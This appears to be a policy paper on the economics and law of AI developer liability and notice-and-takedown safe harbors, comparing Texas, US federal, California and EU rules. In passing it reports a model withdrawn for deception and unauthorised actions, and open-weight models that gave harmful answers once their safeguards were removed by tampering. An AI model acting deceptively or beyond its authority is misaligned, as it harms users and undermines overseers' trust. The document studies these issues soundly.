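Economists usually analyse liability by comparing what a precaution costs a company with how much it reduces the damages the company expects to pay. A company that cares only about money takes the precaution if it saves more than it costs. Developers also care about their reputations, but the comparison shows whether a safe harbor would give them more or less reason to take precautions.

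### A worked example

Suppose a developer is about to release a hosted model. It can spend $5 million on care, such as filtering the training data and testing the model before release. Care lowers the chance that the model has a harmful capability from 20% to 5%. If the model has one, people who exploit it would do $100 million of harm, half of it before the developer can respond to a notice. A fix costs $2 million and prevents the other half. The calculations below are in millions of dollars.

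If courts always make the developer pay for the harm, spending 2 on a fix saves the developer 50, so it fixes the model as soon as a notice arrives. A harmful capability then costs the developer 52. The developer expects to pay 5 + 0.05 × 52 = 7.6 if it takes care and 0.20 × 52 = 10.4 if it doesn't, so it takes care.

Now suppose a safe harbor protects every developer that promptly fixes a problem after receiving notice. The developer then pays for fixes but not for harm. Its expected cost is 5.1 if it takes care and 0.4 if it doesn't, so it takes no care. The total cost to society, including harm to victims, rises from 7.6 to 10.4, of which victims bear 10.

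A narrower safe harbor could protect only developers that took care before release and also made the fix. A careful developer would then expect to pay 5.1, while a careless one would still expect to pay 10.4. The developer therefore takes care, and has a stronger reason to than under full liability, because care saves it 5.3 instead of 2.8.

### When courts rarely impose liability

So far, the example assumes that courts always impose liability and that the developer can always pay. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) argues that whether lawsuits or safety rules control a risk better depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. A developer usually knows its model better than a regulator does, which favours lawsuits. But for many AI harms, the developer may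 be unable to pay and may not be sued, both of which favour safety rules.

His formal model, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), has the injurer choose the level of care *x* that minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

where *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident, *q* is the chance that the injurer is sued for it, *h* is the harm and *y* is everything the injurer owns. If *q* is below 1, or *y* is below *h*, the injurer takes less care than it should.

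For AI developers, *q* may be very low. A company hit by malware may never find out which model helped write it, and *Cox v. Sony* shows that courts can be reluctant to hold a business responsible for what its customers do. Suppose a court would impose liability only 3% of the time. Without a safe harbor, a fix that costs 2 reduces the developer's expected damages by 3% of 50, or 1.5, so the developer doesn't make it. With the safe harbor, the same fix removes all of the developer's expected damages, which are 3% of 100, or 3, so the developer makes it. The developer neglects care under both rules, but the total cost to society falls from 20 to 10.4.

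This is the best result for the safe harbor so far, but it holds only when the chance of liability is between 2% and 4%. Below 2%, the developer doesn't make the fix even with the safe harbor. Above 4%, it would make the fix anyway, so up to about 63% the safe harbor only deprives victims of compensation. Above 63%, the safe harbor leads the developer to neglect care it would otherwise have taken. These limits depend on invented numbers, and a more expensive fix would widen the range in which the safe harbor helps. If the fix meant withdrawing a popular model at a cost of 20, that range would run from 20% to about 33%, above which the developer would have taken care without the safe harbor.

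The safe harbor encourages developers to repair a model by removing their liability for harm that has already happened, but this also removes their reason to take care beforehand. A penalty for ignoring a valid notice would avoid this problem because the developer would stay liable for the earlier harm. In the 3% case, an expected penalty of just over 0.5 would be enough to make the fix worthwhile.

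### Developers that cannot pay

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell examines injurers whose assets are worth less than the harm they might cause. Someone with $30,000 treats a possible $100,000 judgment as if it were $30,000, since a court can't take more than that. An electric company with $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because most of those losses would fall on other people.

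Suppose courts always impose liability, but the developer in the example has assets of only 30. Care costs 5 but reduces its expected losses by only 4.5 (15% of 30), so it doesn't take care. By the time a notice arrives, the capability has already done 50 of harm and the developer will lose all its assets, so it has no reason to pay for a fix. With a safe harbor, a fix costing 2 would save the company.

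The table shows the total cost to society under each rule.

| Situation | No safe harbor | Safe harbor for any developer that makes the fix | Safe harbor only for developers that also took care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability is certain and the developer can pay | 7.6 | 10.4 | 7.6 |
| Liability is certain but the developer has only 30 | 20 | 10.4 | 7.6 |
| Courts impose liability 3% of the time | 20 | 10.4 | 20 |

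Requiring care works well for the developer with few assets, which would rather spend 5 on care than risk losing 30. Shavell proves more generally that injurers start taking proper care at a lower level of wealth if doing so lets them escape liability than if they are liable for every accident.

The same requirement fails when courts rarely impose liability. The developer won't spend 5 on care to escape expected damages of 0.6, and once it has neglected care, making the fix can't earn it protection. In this example, at least, injurers who can't pay and injurers who are rarely sued need different rules. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005), in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, challenge the usual view that both respond to the law in the same way.

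A regulator could solve the problem in the last row by requiring care directly. With mandatory care and a 3% chance of liability, society's cost is 10, because the developer still has no reason to make the fix. Adding the safe harbor lowers the cost to 7.6. Forgiving past harm is much safer when the developer has to take care anyway. Shavell finds that lawsuits and safety rules often work best together, unless liability is so weak that it adds nothing. But the regulator in his model can't tell how dangerous each company is and has to set one standard for all, so some companies take too much care and others too little. The model also assumes that the regulator can check whether a company complied, which is harder for a training-data filter than for a fire exit.

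Even a safe harbor that requires care would allow too many risky releases. The careful developer expects to pay 5.1, but its model costs society 7.6. It would therefore release a model that earns it 6, even if nobody else benefited.

Insurance alone doesn't fill the gap. If the developer with assets of 30 bought cover for 100, seven-tenths of the premium would go toward damages it couldn't pay itself, so it would probably buy less cover or none.

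### When a fix stops less of the harm

In the example, half the harm happens before the fix, but once people have copied a model's weights, a fix may prevent no harm at all. If it prevents none and the chance of liability is 3%, the safe harbor still leads the developer to spend 2 on a fix, since this removes expected damages of 3. Society's cost then rises from 20 to 20.4. If liability is certain, the safe harbor raises the cost much more, from 10 to 20.4, because the developer would take care without it but neglects care with it.

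The next table varies the share of the harm that happens before a fix. The safe harbor here protects any developer that makes the fix, and the developer has enough money to pay damages.

| Share of harm before the fix | Liability certain, no safe harbor | Liability certain, safe harbor | Liability 3%, no safe harbor | Liability 3%, safe harbor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
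| 50% | 7.6 | 10.4 | 20 | 10.4 |
| 90% | 9.6 | 18.4 | 20 | 18.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 20.4 | 20 | 20.4 |

The safe harbor makes no difference when a fix stops 90% of the harm, because the developer would make the fix anyway and spending 5 on care would be wasteful for both the developer and society. If a fix stops almost nothing, the safe harbor would do little good and could do a lot of damage.

A sensible rule would therefore give developers a reason to stay able to repair their models. Copyright law may have given them a reason to give up that ability. In a law journal note written before *Cox*, Anderson points out that a company selling a product with substantial lawful uses may escape liability for its customers' infringement only if it has no continuing relationship with them. A developer that publishes weights and has no further involvement could use this defence more easily than one that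 runs its model and can update it. In April 2025, a judge gave weight to that continuing relationship when he let the New York Times pursue its claims against OpenAI and Microsoft. *Cox* has since narrowed this kind of liability for copyright, but a law on harmful capabilities could easily create the same bad incentive.

### The economics of platform liability

According to Spier and Van Loo's *Foundations for Platform Liability*, courts and legislatures gave online platforms immunity partly because they feared that liability would chill innovation and growth. They also speculated that platforms already had enough commercial reason to police bad actors.

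A platform's commercial reason to prevent harm depends on who gets hurt. Lefouili and Madio (2021), in *The Economics of Platform Liability*, observe that an online marketplace has reason to remove dishonest sellers if cheated buyers would otherwise leave. It has less reason if buyers have nowhere else to go, and a piracy site has no reason to remove the films its users came for. An AI developer similarly has good commercial reasons to fix a model that misleads its own customers. But most victims of a cyberattack or a pathogen would not be the developer's customers, and the attacker would have no reason to stop using a model that had helped.

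*Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) models a platform that charges firms for access to its users. Some of the firms are harmful, and the platform can spend money to detect and block them. If the harmful firms could pay for all the harm they cause, holding them liable would be enough to deter them. If they can't, holding the platform liable gives it a reason to charge firms more or to look for the harmful ones. The model fits AI misuse fairly well, since a terrorist who caused an epidemic could not be expected to compensate the victims.

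In the basic model, blocking a harmful firm costs the platform the fee the firm would have paid. The platform therefore has no reason to look for harmful firms unless it expects to pay more than that fee in damages for each one. Suppose an AI subscriber pays $240 a year and has a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing $100 million of harm. The expected harm is $5,000, but if the developer has a 3% chance of being held liable, it expects to pay only $150, which is less than the $240 it would lose by blocking the subscriber.

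Hua and Spier also find that too much liability can lead a platform to check firms excessively, because it doesn't bear all the losses of the firms it blocks. A developer that feared enormous damages might similarly shut out virologists, whose subscriptions earn it very little.

*Efficient copyright filters for online hosting platforms* (De Chiara, Manna and colleagues, 2024) has the closest model to notice-and-takedown. In it, a platform chooses how strict to make its upload filter. The share of lawful uploads that the filter wrongly blocks is proportional to the share of infringing uploads it catches. If the ratio is 0.1, a filter that catches 80% of infringing uploads also blocks 8% of lawful ones. A copyright owner sends notices about the infringing uploads that get through. Under the safe harbor, the platform isn't liable for infringement it removes after a notice, so it relies on notices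 and spends too little on its filter.

De Chiara and colleagues would withdraw this protection from established platforms. In a later summary, *The Economics of Online Copyright* (2025), they propose that a platform should expect to lose money each time an infringement is detected, even if it complies with the notice. The money could go to the state, and the amount would depend on the harm to the copyright owner and how much users and creators value the content. Copyright owners would also pay a penalty if a court upheld the platform's refusal to remove something, because penalizing only the platform could make it remove too much.

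In the worked example, a charge of 50 for each harmful capability that comes to light would restore the original comparison between 7.6 and 10.4. The charge would work even when victims rarely sued, if a regulator collected it. But the regulator would have to estimate how much harm a capability had already done, and De Chiara and colleagues admit that even their copyright scheme needs a lot of information. A developer that owed $50 million for every valid notice would also contest the notices and hide any harmful capabilities it discovered on its own.

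In *Rethinking Liability Rules for Online Hosting Platforms*, Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2019) prefer a negligence rule to either a complete exemption or liability for every harm. A platform would be liable only if it took too little care, and the required care would be higher for severe harms and for harms spread over many victims. This rule resembles a safe harbor that requires care, and both are weaker when victims rarely sue.

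### Reasons not to look

Wilful blindness means deliberately avoiding knowledge of something one suspects. Suppose the developer in the example has neglected care but could still pay 4 on the day of release for a test that would catch a harmful capability half the time. The test would prevent an expected 5 of harm (0.20 × 0.5 × 50), so it is worth running. But if the developer is protected until somebody sends a notice, it would pay the full cost of a test that benefits only the victims.

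Looking can also make a company worse off legally, because a host that reviews uploads has to act on what it finds. cep's *Liability for illegal content online* concludes that European providers had little incentive to look. Buiten and colleagues want an explicit "Good Samaritan" clause that treats platforms that look voluntarily no worse than those that don't. Such a clause would remove the legal penalty for looking, but the developer in the example would still lose 4 by looking.

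American courts often treat wilful blindness as knowledge, but the doctrine applies only to a company that already suspected the truth and took steps to avoid confirming it. A developer that has never tested its model on biology may have no specific suspicion to confirm.

Ordinary liability can also discourage developers from looking for harmful capabilities, which is probably the best argument for some kind of safe harbor. In the early 1990s, Colorado penalised the brewer Coors over emissions it had discovered through its own audit. Companies complained that they were being punished for finding problems regulators might have missed. Several states responded by keeping companies' environmental audits out of court. In 1995 the federal Environmental Protection Agency adopted its own policy to encourage companies to find, disclose and correct violations.

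An AI developer could face the same problem. Suppose that in the 3% case, the developer considers retesting the model after the capability has done half its harm. If the test finds the capability, the company's own records may raise the chance of liability to 50%, which would raise its expected bill for the harm already done from 1.5 to 25. A safe harbor for capabilities that developers find and report themselves would reduce that bill to the 2 that the fix costs. A safe harbor that only an outsider's notice could trigger would not give the developer this reason to test.

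Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, treat looking for violations and correcting them as separate decisions that each need their own incentive. They show that the usual remedies don't provide both incentives, and propose making a company's fine depend on how hard it investigated. Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues (2002), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, add that companies can audit themselves more cheaply and effectively than regulators can, but are too often afraid to.

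For AI, a regulator would have to judge the quality of the search as well as the money spent on it. In the Booster experiment, a weak test made a poor defence look nearly perfect. Whether the developer let outsiders test the model would be a useful sign, and one harder to fake than a testing budget. Anderson suggests, for copyright, that a court could count a developer's reluctance to allow outside research as an unreasonable choice.

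### Competition to release first

Care takes time, and a developer that spends three months on tests may lose customers to a rival. Under full liability, care saves the developer in the example 2.8, so it will skip care if releasing sooner is worth more than that. Under the safe harbor that requires care, the saving is 5.3, so releasing sooner would have to be worth almost twice as much before the developer skipped care. A safe harbor for anyone who makes a fix adds to the pressure to skip care, because it makes neglect 4.7 cheaper than care even before the developer counts any gain from releasing early.

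De Chiara and colleagues describe a 2018 model by Beard and others in which limited liability for platforms has a similar effect. Platforms with a lot of illegal material are the most profitable, but platforms with legitimate content can survive alongside them when the risk of liability is higher. If AI developers compete under a rule that exempts them from liability for early harm, careful developers may likewise lose business to careless ones.

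Customers could reward careful developers, for example by choosing one that promised to pay for any harm its model caused. Platforms seem unlikely to make such promises unless forced to. In Zennyo (2023), *Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third-Party Goods?*, a platform that can choose how to share liability with its sellers takes on none, because taking on any would make the sellers invest less in safety.

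Developers sometimes resist competitive pressure to release a model, as OpenAI did when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. But that model's problems were deception and unauthorised actions, which would have hurt OpenAI's own customers. Competition gives a developer much less reason to delay a model that its customers like and that is dangerous only to other people.

### Which harms can wait for a notice

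A safe harbor is easier to defend for harms that mostly happen after a fix is possible. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) lists intimate image abuse, cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the main risks from AI models, and notes that later modifications may add more risk if the weights are public. The table adds defamation and assumes the developer can still change the model.

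| Harm | What a fix comes too late for | What a fix can still stop |
|---|---|---|
| Defamation | Answers that people have already read, though a correction may undo some of the damage | Most later repetitions of the falsehood |
| Intimate images | Images already made, which can keep circulating | New images and new victims |
| Cyberattack | Stolen data, ransom payments and attack code already written | Later attacks by people who still need the model |
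| Biological weapons | Help already given, even if the attack comes much later | Help to people who haven't yet asked |

The share of harm that occurs before a fix can't settle the question alone, because a small share of an enormous harm can still be large. In the worked example, care costs 5 and reduces the chance of a harmful capability by 15 percentage points, so it is worth taking if the harm before a fix exceeds about $31 million, whatever the total harm.

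Defamation will seldom reach that level. If a false story costs each victim $500,000 before the developer blocks it, the model would have to defame more than 60 people to reach it. The victims are identifiable and have a strong reason to complain, so they are likely to send a notice early. Notice-and-takedown seems reasonable for defamation, as long as the developer acts on the notice.

For intimate images, the total can grow quickly. If each victim suffers $10,000 in harm, about 3,100 victims would be enough, and a popular image tool could have that many before anyone proved that its safeguards were failing. Fixing the safeguards would protect other people but do almost nothing for those already harmed. Developers can also easily foresee this misuse, so they have little excuse for waiting for a complaint.

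The harm from cyberattacks varies the most. A model that exploits known flaws may do limited harm if people update their software quickly, but one that finds new flaws could do hundreds of millions of dollars of harm in the days or weeks it takes to train a new classifier. The same ability helps defenders, so a developer that held the model back for too long could leave software less secure.

For biological weapons, the date of the attack matters less than the date the attacker got help from the model. Someone could obtain instructions in the model's first week and use them a year later, after the developer had repaired the model and qualified for protection. A fix can still reduce the risk. If people seek such help at a steady rate and the model stays in service for a year, a fix six weeks after release comes before about seven-eighths of the requests.

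But the remaining eighth is far too much. Suppose the capability creates a 1% chance of an outbreak that costs $1 trillion, so the expected harm is $10 billion. If that harm builds up at a steady rate, the part that a fix comes too late to prevent passes $31 million a little more than a day after release. The biologist in the original example took a month to find the problem. No developer could pay for such an outbreak, and money can't reverse the deaths that would make up much of the loss, so neither the threat of a lawsuit nor protection from one gives the developer enough reason to take care before release.

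## Laws and proposals that tie protection to a developer's conduct

Lawmakers and scholars have written several rules that link a developer's legal risk to its tests, warnings or repairs. None is a notice-and-takedown safe harbor for harmful capabilities, but together they contain most of the parts such a safe harbor would need.

### Sixty days to repair, thirty days to warn

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* contains the closest thing to a takedown notice with a deadline. Before suing a company, the state's attorney general must warn it in writing and name the provisions it has broken. If the company fixes the violation within a 60-day cure period, documents how, and changes its internal policies to prevent another, the attorney general can't sue. Victims can't sue under the Act.

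A company that doesn't cure the violation owes $10,000 to $12,000 if a court considers it curable and $80,000 to $200,000 if not. It also owes $2,000 to $40,000 for each day the violation continues. A developer that refused to make a $2 million repair would owe that much in daily penalties after 1,000 days at the lowest rate and 50 days at the highest.

Sixty days is a long time to fix a hosted model. OpenAI closed the gap in GPT-6.2 Astra in a week, and Anthropic repaired Fable 5 in at most 18 days. The Act also doesn't require anyone to test the fix. The company only has to send a statement with supporting documents, and the penalty for breaching that statement is the same $10,000 to $12,000.

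The separate category for uncurable violations is a better idea, because it keeps a company from earning protection with a repair that can't undo the violation. But the Act doesn't define "uncurable", so a company may not know whether its violation can be cured until a court decides.

Another clause protects a company that discovers its own violation through feedback from someone else or through testing, including red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. This reduces the legal risk of looking for problems, but as written the clause doesn't require the company to fix what it finds. Read literally, it could therefore free the developer from liability after the biologist's notice, even if the developer did nothing in response, though a court might well read the clause more narrowly.

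In her case the Act probably wouldn't apply anyway. Ferraro and Saber (2025), in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation*, point out that it prohibits only a few intentional harms, although it gives the state wider powers to investigate. For example, a developer breaks the law if it aims to encourage violence or crime, but not if a criminal happens to find its model useful. The Act covers models that developers give away as well as those they sell. But a developer isn't liable when somebody else uses its system in a prohibited way, which protects most publishers of open weights.

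The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in the U.S. Senate in June 2025, would give AI developers immunity for errors their products make when licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use them to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a description of the model's training data, tests and limits, along with the instructions that shape its behaviour, but would not have to fix the model's faults. The developer could leave out only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each omission in writing.

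The developer would have 30 days to update these documents after releasing a new version or discovering a new and material way for the product to fail, but it wouldn't have to fix the failure. If it missed the deadline, it would lose its immunity only for later harm that the missing update caused. Senator Cynthia Lummis' office denies in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) that this is blanket immunity, and the bill does exclude recklessness and wilful misconduct.

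A duty to warn makes sense when the recipient wants to avoid the harm. A doctor who reads that a model confuses two drugs can check its answers, but a warning that a model gives good advice on growing pathogens would mainly help people who want to misuse it. The bill also wouldn't cover that problem, since it defines an error as a false, misleading or incomplete output, or a failure to do what the product promised.

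The bill has no special rule for open-source releases, but developers who make them could meet its conditions more easily than a duty to repair, because they can update a web page even when they can't update other people's copies of the weights. PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025) lists the bill as still in the Senate Commerce Committee. The bill will lapse in January 2027 if Congress doesn't pass it first.

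### Credit for care before release

California considered giving careful developers much stronger protection, but abandoned the idea. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analyses the first version of a bill under which the attorney general would have designated private organisations to certify AI models. A certifier would have checked that the developer took "heightened care" before and after release. If a model injured someone or damaged property while its certificate was valid, the developer would have had a complete defence against a lawsuit over the harm, except for intentional misconduct.

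The committee gave the example of a company that buys a certified driving system and puts it on the road despite noticing serious safety problems. If a car then killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer. The committee also feared that certifiers would lower their standards to attract customers, and that a developer with a certificate would have little economic reason to keep looking for new risks. A certifier that did its job badly would lose only its designation. Fathom, the organisation sponsoring the bill, hoped to become a certifier.

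SB 813's author agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would assume the developer had taken due care unless it saw evidence to the contrary. Legislators later dropped the presumption too, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show.

California's governor signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to write criteria for designating expert auditors, which the law calls independent verification organizations. Developers don't have to hire an auditor. If someone sues over harm from a model, an audit that meets the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reported that a companion law sets up a state registry of AI auditors.

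This probably changes little for a developer in court. Trial lawyers who opposed the original bill argued that a company could already defend itself by showing it met good safety standards.

Neither version has a special rule for open-source models. Under the early bill, a certificate covered a particular model, and certifiers had to say which updates would require a new one. Anyone who retrained published weights would have created an uncertified model, and it isn't clear whether the original developer would have kept its defence.

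In *From safe harbours to AI harbours*, Lin and Guan (2025) propose a copyright safe harbor that assigns different duties to different companies. They argue that section 512 doesn't fit AI because several companies share responsibility for what a model produces, those companies help create the output instead of just storing it, and each output goes straight to one user, so a copyright owner can't easily find it.

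Under the plan, companies that supply training data would disclose where it came from. Developers would select the data carefully, limit how much the model memorises and watermark its output. Deployers, the companies that run models for users, would filter output, handle complaints and act against repeat infringers. An AI Division within the Copyright Office would certify and audit companies.

This division of labour suits open-weight models fairly well, because the developer can carry out most of its duties before release. But someone who runs the weights on his own computer is in effect his own deployer. He won't filter his own requests or handle complaints about himself, so the plan has no remedy for a person who downloads a model to misuse it.

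Anderson proposes that courts in copyright cases ask whether the developer had a reasonable alternative that would have reduced infringement, either in the model's design or in the developer's processes, such as red-teaming, filtering and closing the accounts of repeat infringers. This test would replace the rule that protects products with substantial lawful uses. A developer that publishes weights and ends its relationship with users would lose an automatic advantage and have to show that its choices before release were reasonable.

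The test adapts well to new technology, but a developer couldn't know in advance whether its precautions were enough. Anderson acknowledges that courts would struggle to work out which precautions were available and reasonable at a given time, especially when developers keep their methods secret. Because *Cox* made contributory infringement depend on intent, courts probably couldn't adopt this test unless Congress changed the law.

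### European duties to repair

The European Union has taken a different approach, in which developers must fix some problems whether or not they get anything in return.

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers hardware and software that companies supply commercially. A manufacturer must deal with security vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected lifetime if that is shorter. If it knows or has reason to believe that the product doesn't meet the Act's security requirements, it must immediately fix the problem, or withdraw or recall the product.

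The *Cyber Resilience Act* also sets reporting deadlines. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send fuller information within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. The Act set September 11, 2026 as the start date for these duties, but most of its provisions apply only from December 11, 2027.

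A harmful capability is probably not a vulnerability in this sense. The Act is meant to protect products and their users from attack, and a model that writes malware for use against somebody else may have no security flaw itself. Still, a law can require repairs without first giving companies immunity, as this Act does. The Take It Down Act takes the same approach to the removal of intimate images.

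Open-source software falls under the Act only if its maker supplies it commercially, for instance by charging for support or using it to sell other services. Foundations and companies that support open-source projects intended for commercial use have lighter duties, such as keeping a documented security policy (Springlex's *Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024)). Hosting software on an open repository doesn't count as supplying it, so a site like Hugging Face would usually not have a supplier's duties.

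The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, lets people injured by a defective product claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving that it was careless. It applies to products that companies put on the market after December 8, 2026. According to the preamble, which Lexaris reproduces, software counts as a product even when people use it over the internet, and providers of AI systems count as manufacturers.

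A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it released the product. It loses this defence if the defect comes from a missing safety update and the manufacturer still controls the product, which includes being able to supply updates. A developer that left a known danger in a hosted model would therefore struggle to argue that the model had seemed safe at release.

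For a capability that was in the model from the start, the more important defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The developer's own ignorance isn't enough. If the biologist found the problem with ordinary tests, the developer could have found it too, so the defence would fail even if the developer never ran those tests.

The Directive comes close to ruling out a safe harbor for the claims it covers. National law may not limit or exclude a manufacturer's liability to an injured person, so a member state couldn't let a later fix release the developer from liability for earlier injuries. A criminal's part in the harm doesn't reduce the developer's liability either.

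But the Directive leaves out many of the losses that AI misuse could cause. Only individuals can claim, and not for property they use exclusively for work, so a company hit by ransomware can't claim under it. The preamble also says that information is not a product. A developer might argue that its model gave an attacker accurate information and worked exactly as designed, and it isn't clear how courts would respond.

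The Directive doesn't apply to open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. But giving a model away doesn't automatically exempt it. The IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals, notes that supplying software in exchange for personal data can count as commercial.

### Withdrawal on the Commission's order

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many different tasks. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer that refuses. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

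The Commission can also request safety measures if its own evaluation raises a serious and well-founded concern about a systemic risk, roughly a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Before requesting them, it can open a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

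That last step is the closest the Act comes to a safe harbor. It protects the developer from further action by the Commission over the same problem, but victims can still sue. It is also a better procedure than the American order that took Fable 5 offline, which, according to Anthropic, gave no specific details of the danger.

Open-source developers are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork unless their models pose a systemic risk, but the Commission can order them, like any other developer, to withdraw a model. Such an order would stop only new downloads from the developer's own site.

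| Rule | What triggers it | Time allowed | What the developer must do | What the developer gains | Open-source releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas AI law (in force) | Attorney general's written warning | 60 days | Fix the violation, document the fix and change policies | The state can't sue | Covered, even if free |
| RISE Act (bill) | New version or newly discovered failure | 30 days | Update public documents | Immunity for errors in professional use | No special rule |
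| SB 813, first version (dropped) | Certification | Certificate must be valid at the time of injury | Pass checks on its care | Complete defence, except for intentional misconduct | No special rule |
| SB 813, as signed | Voluntary audit | None | Nothing compulsory | Evidence that a court can weigh | No special rule |
| AI harbour, by Lin and Guan (proposal) | Certification | Continuing duties | Select data, limit memorisation, watermark output | Copyright immunity | Developer's duties fall mostly before release |
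| Reasonable-design test, by Anderson (proposal) | Copyright lawsuit | Court decides case by case | Use reasonable designs and processes | No liability for users' infringement | No automatic advantage for cutting ties with users |
| Cyber Resilience Act (mostly from December 2027) | Knowledge of a security problem | Immediate correction; first report of an exploited flaw in 24 hours | Repair, withdraw or recall | No immunity | Exempt unless commercial; lighter duties for supporting organisations |
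| Product Liability Directive (products released after December 8, 2026) | Injury from a defective product | None | Compensate the victim | No immunity for a later fix | Exempt if non-commercial |
| AI Act, Article 93 (enforceable since August 2026) | Commission's request | Commission decides | Reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Binding commitments can end the Commission's case | Covered |

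### When the wrong is already complete

Some lawyers would object that a later fix can't make up for an earlier wrong. In *No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training*, Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026) argue that a developer infringes copyright at the moment it copies protected works without permission to train a model. They assume for the sake of argument that unlearning works perfectly, so that the model answers as if it had never seen the works. Even then, they argue, the developer is like a thief who returns stolen property, which may reduce the punishment but doesn't undo the theft.

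They add that the weights may themselves be an illegal copy if anyone can recover the works from them, even when a filter hides those works from ordinary users. The owners might also have claims for breach of contract or for the developer's profits.

Their premise that unauthorised training is infringement is disputed. They cite a 2025 ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, but the judge found that training on the books was fair use and objected to the company's library of pirated copies.

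The argument also carries over only partly to harmful capabilities. A developer doesn't wrong anyone by training on virology papers it obtained lawfully. Any wrongdoing would come later, if it released the model without proper tests or ignored a notice. If the model is fixed before anyone misuses it, there is no injury to undo.

Utsunomiya and colleagues are right that a fix doesn't undo harm someone has already suffered. But their argument is about existing law, and a legislature can forgive a completed wrong. Section 512, for example, protects a host from damages for infringement that happened before a notice arrived. They do show that forgiveness leaves the victim to bear the loss, which is easier to justify when the harm came from a false sentence that the developer soon corrected than when someone died.

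### A combined design

A law could combine the better parts of these rules. Developers of the most capable models would have to test them for a published list of harms before release, and an independent laboratory would check the results. Open-weight models would also have to pass the tests after being retrained.

Some developers already accept the general idea. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for mandatory outside testing of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The government would block or reverse the release of models that didn't meet high standards. Anthropic could afford such tests more easily than a small rival, so it could gain as well as lose from the proposal.

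Once the developer received a credible notice, it would have to act whether or not it wanted protection from lawsuits. It might have 24 hours to preserve its records and 72 hours to give the regulator a first assessment. If a laboratory reproduced the result, the developer of a hosted model would have to restrict the capability at once and would then have perhaps 30 days to finish a more precise fix. The laboratory would test that fix, since a written statement from the developer wouldn't be enough.

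The law would also include a stay-down rule requiring the developer to rerun the tests from past notices on its other models and before every new release. Hosts could have a simpler rule, like the British exemption for sites that promptly remove an image generator once they know what it is.

A developer that did all this would get some protection from damages, but it is hard to decide how much. Complete immunity would bring back the problem of the driving system. California's amended bill offered a weaker presumption, which any admissible evidence that the court found contrary would have defeated, so it might have protected developers very little. A middle course would be to protect the developer unless the victim could show that the developer hid results, weakened a test or missed a deadline. The same protection should cover capabilities that a developer finds and reports itself, as long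 as it also fixes them.

This protection would not apply to irreversible harms, such as deaths from a pathogen. The regulator would list these harms in advance, so developers wouldn't have to guess as they do in Texas. Developers would still have to test, respond and prevent the capability from returning, and ordinary liability law would determine who pays.

### Small developers and open developers

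Testing would cost large developers little compared with training, but it could be too expensive for a small company or a university. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's inquiry into the hacking of Hugging Face used $400,000 worth of AI tokens, covered by credits that OpenAI paid for. An inquiry into a real attack is more complicated than a routine test, but many academic groups couldn't afford even a small part of that sum.

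An exemption for small companies would be too broad, because one person can remove the safeguards from a very large model and publish the result. Europe's exemptions for non-commercial software are also too broad, because a free model that helps someone grow a pathogen is as dangerous as a paid one. A better exemption would cover any model that a cheap screening test shows to be weak, whoever made it.

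This would still leave a heavy burden on a small company that adapts a powerful model. The Product Liability Directive eases this burden for ordinary products, since a company that modifies one isn't liable for defects in parts its changes didn't affect. But retraining can change weights throughout a model, so the company would struggle to show which abilities it hadn't affected. It would probably have to repeat at least some of the tests.

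Open-weight developers can't repair copies that other people hold, so they couldn't earn protection after release if it depended on an effective repair. Such a rule would favour companies that keep their models closed. The law could let open-weight developers qualify through testing before release, but all 21 open-weight models in TamperBench gave harmful answers after tampering. At present, a model would probably pass only if it had never learned the dangerous material or was too weak to use it. Supporters of open models could reasonably object to this unequal treatment, though it reflects a real difference in what the two kinds of developer can fix.

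### Whether regulators could judge the tests

California's experience suggests that writing good tests is harder than agreeing to have them. The version of SB 813 that the Assembly committee reviewed in July 2026 would have created a commission to publish standards for auditing AI systems. Under the signed law, a state agency decides who is qualified to audit, and applicants can propose their own benchmarks and methods. Even choosing certifiers under the earlier bill might have added significantly to the state Department of Justice's work, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

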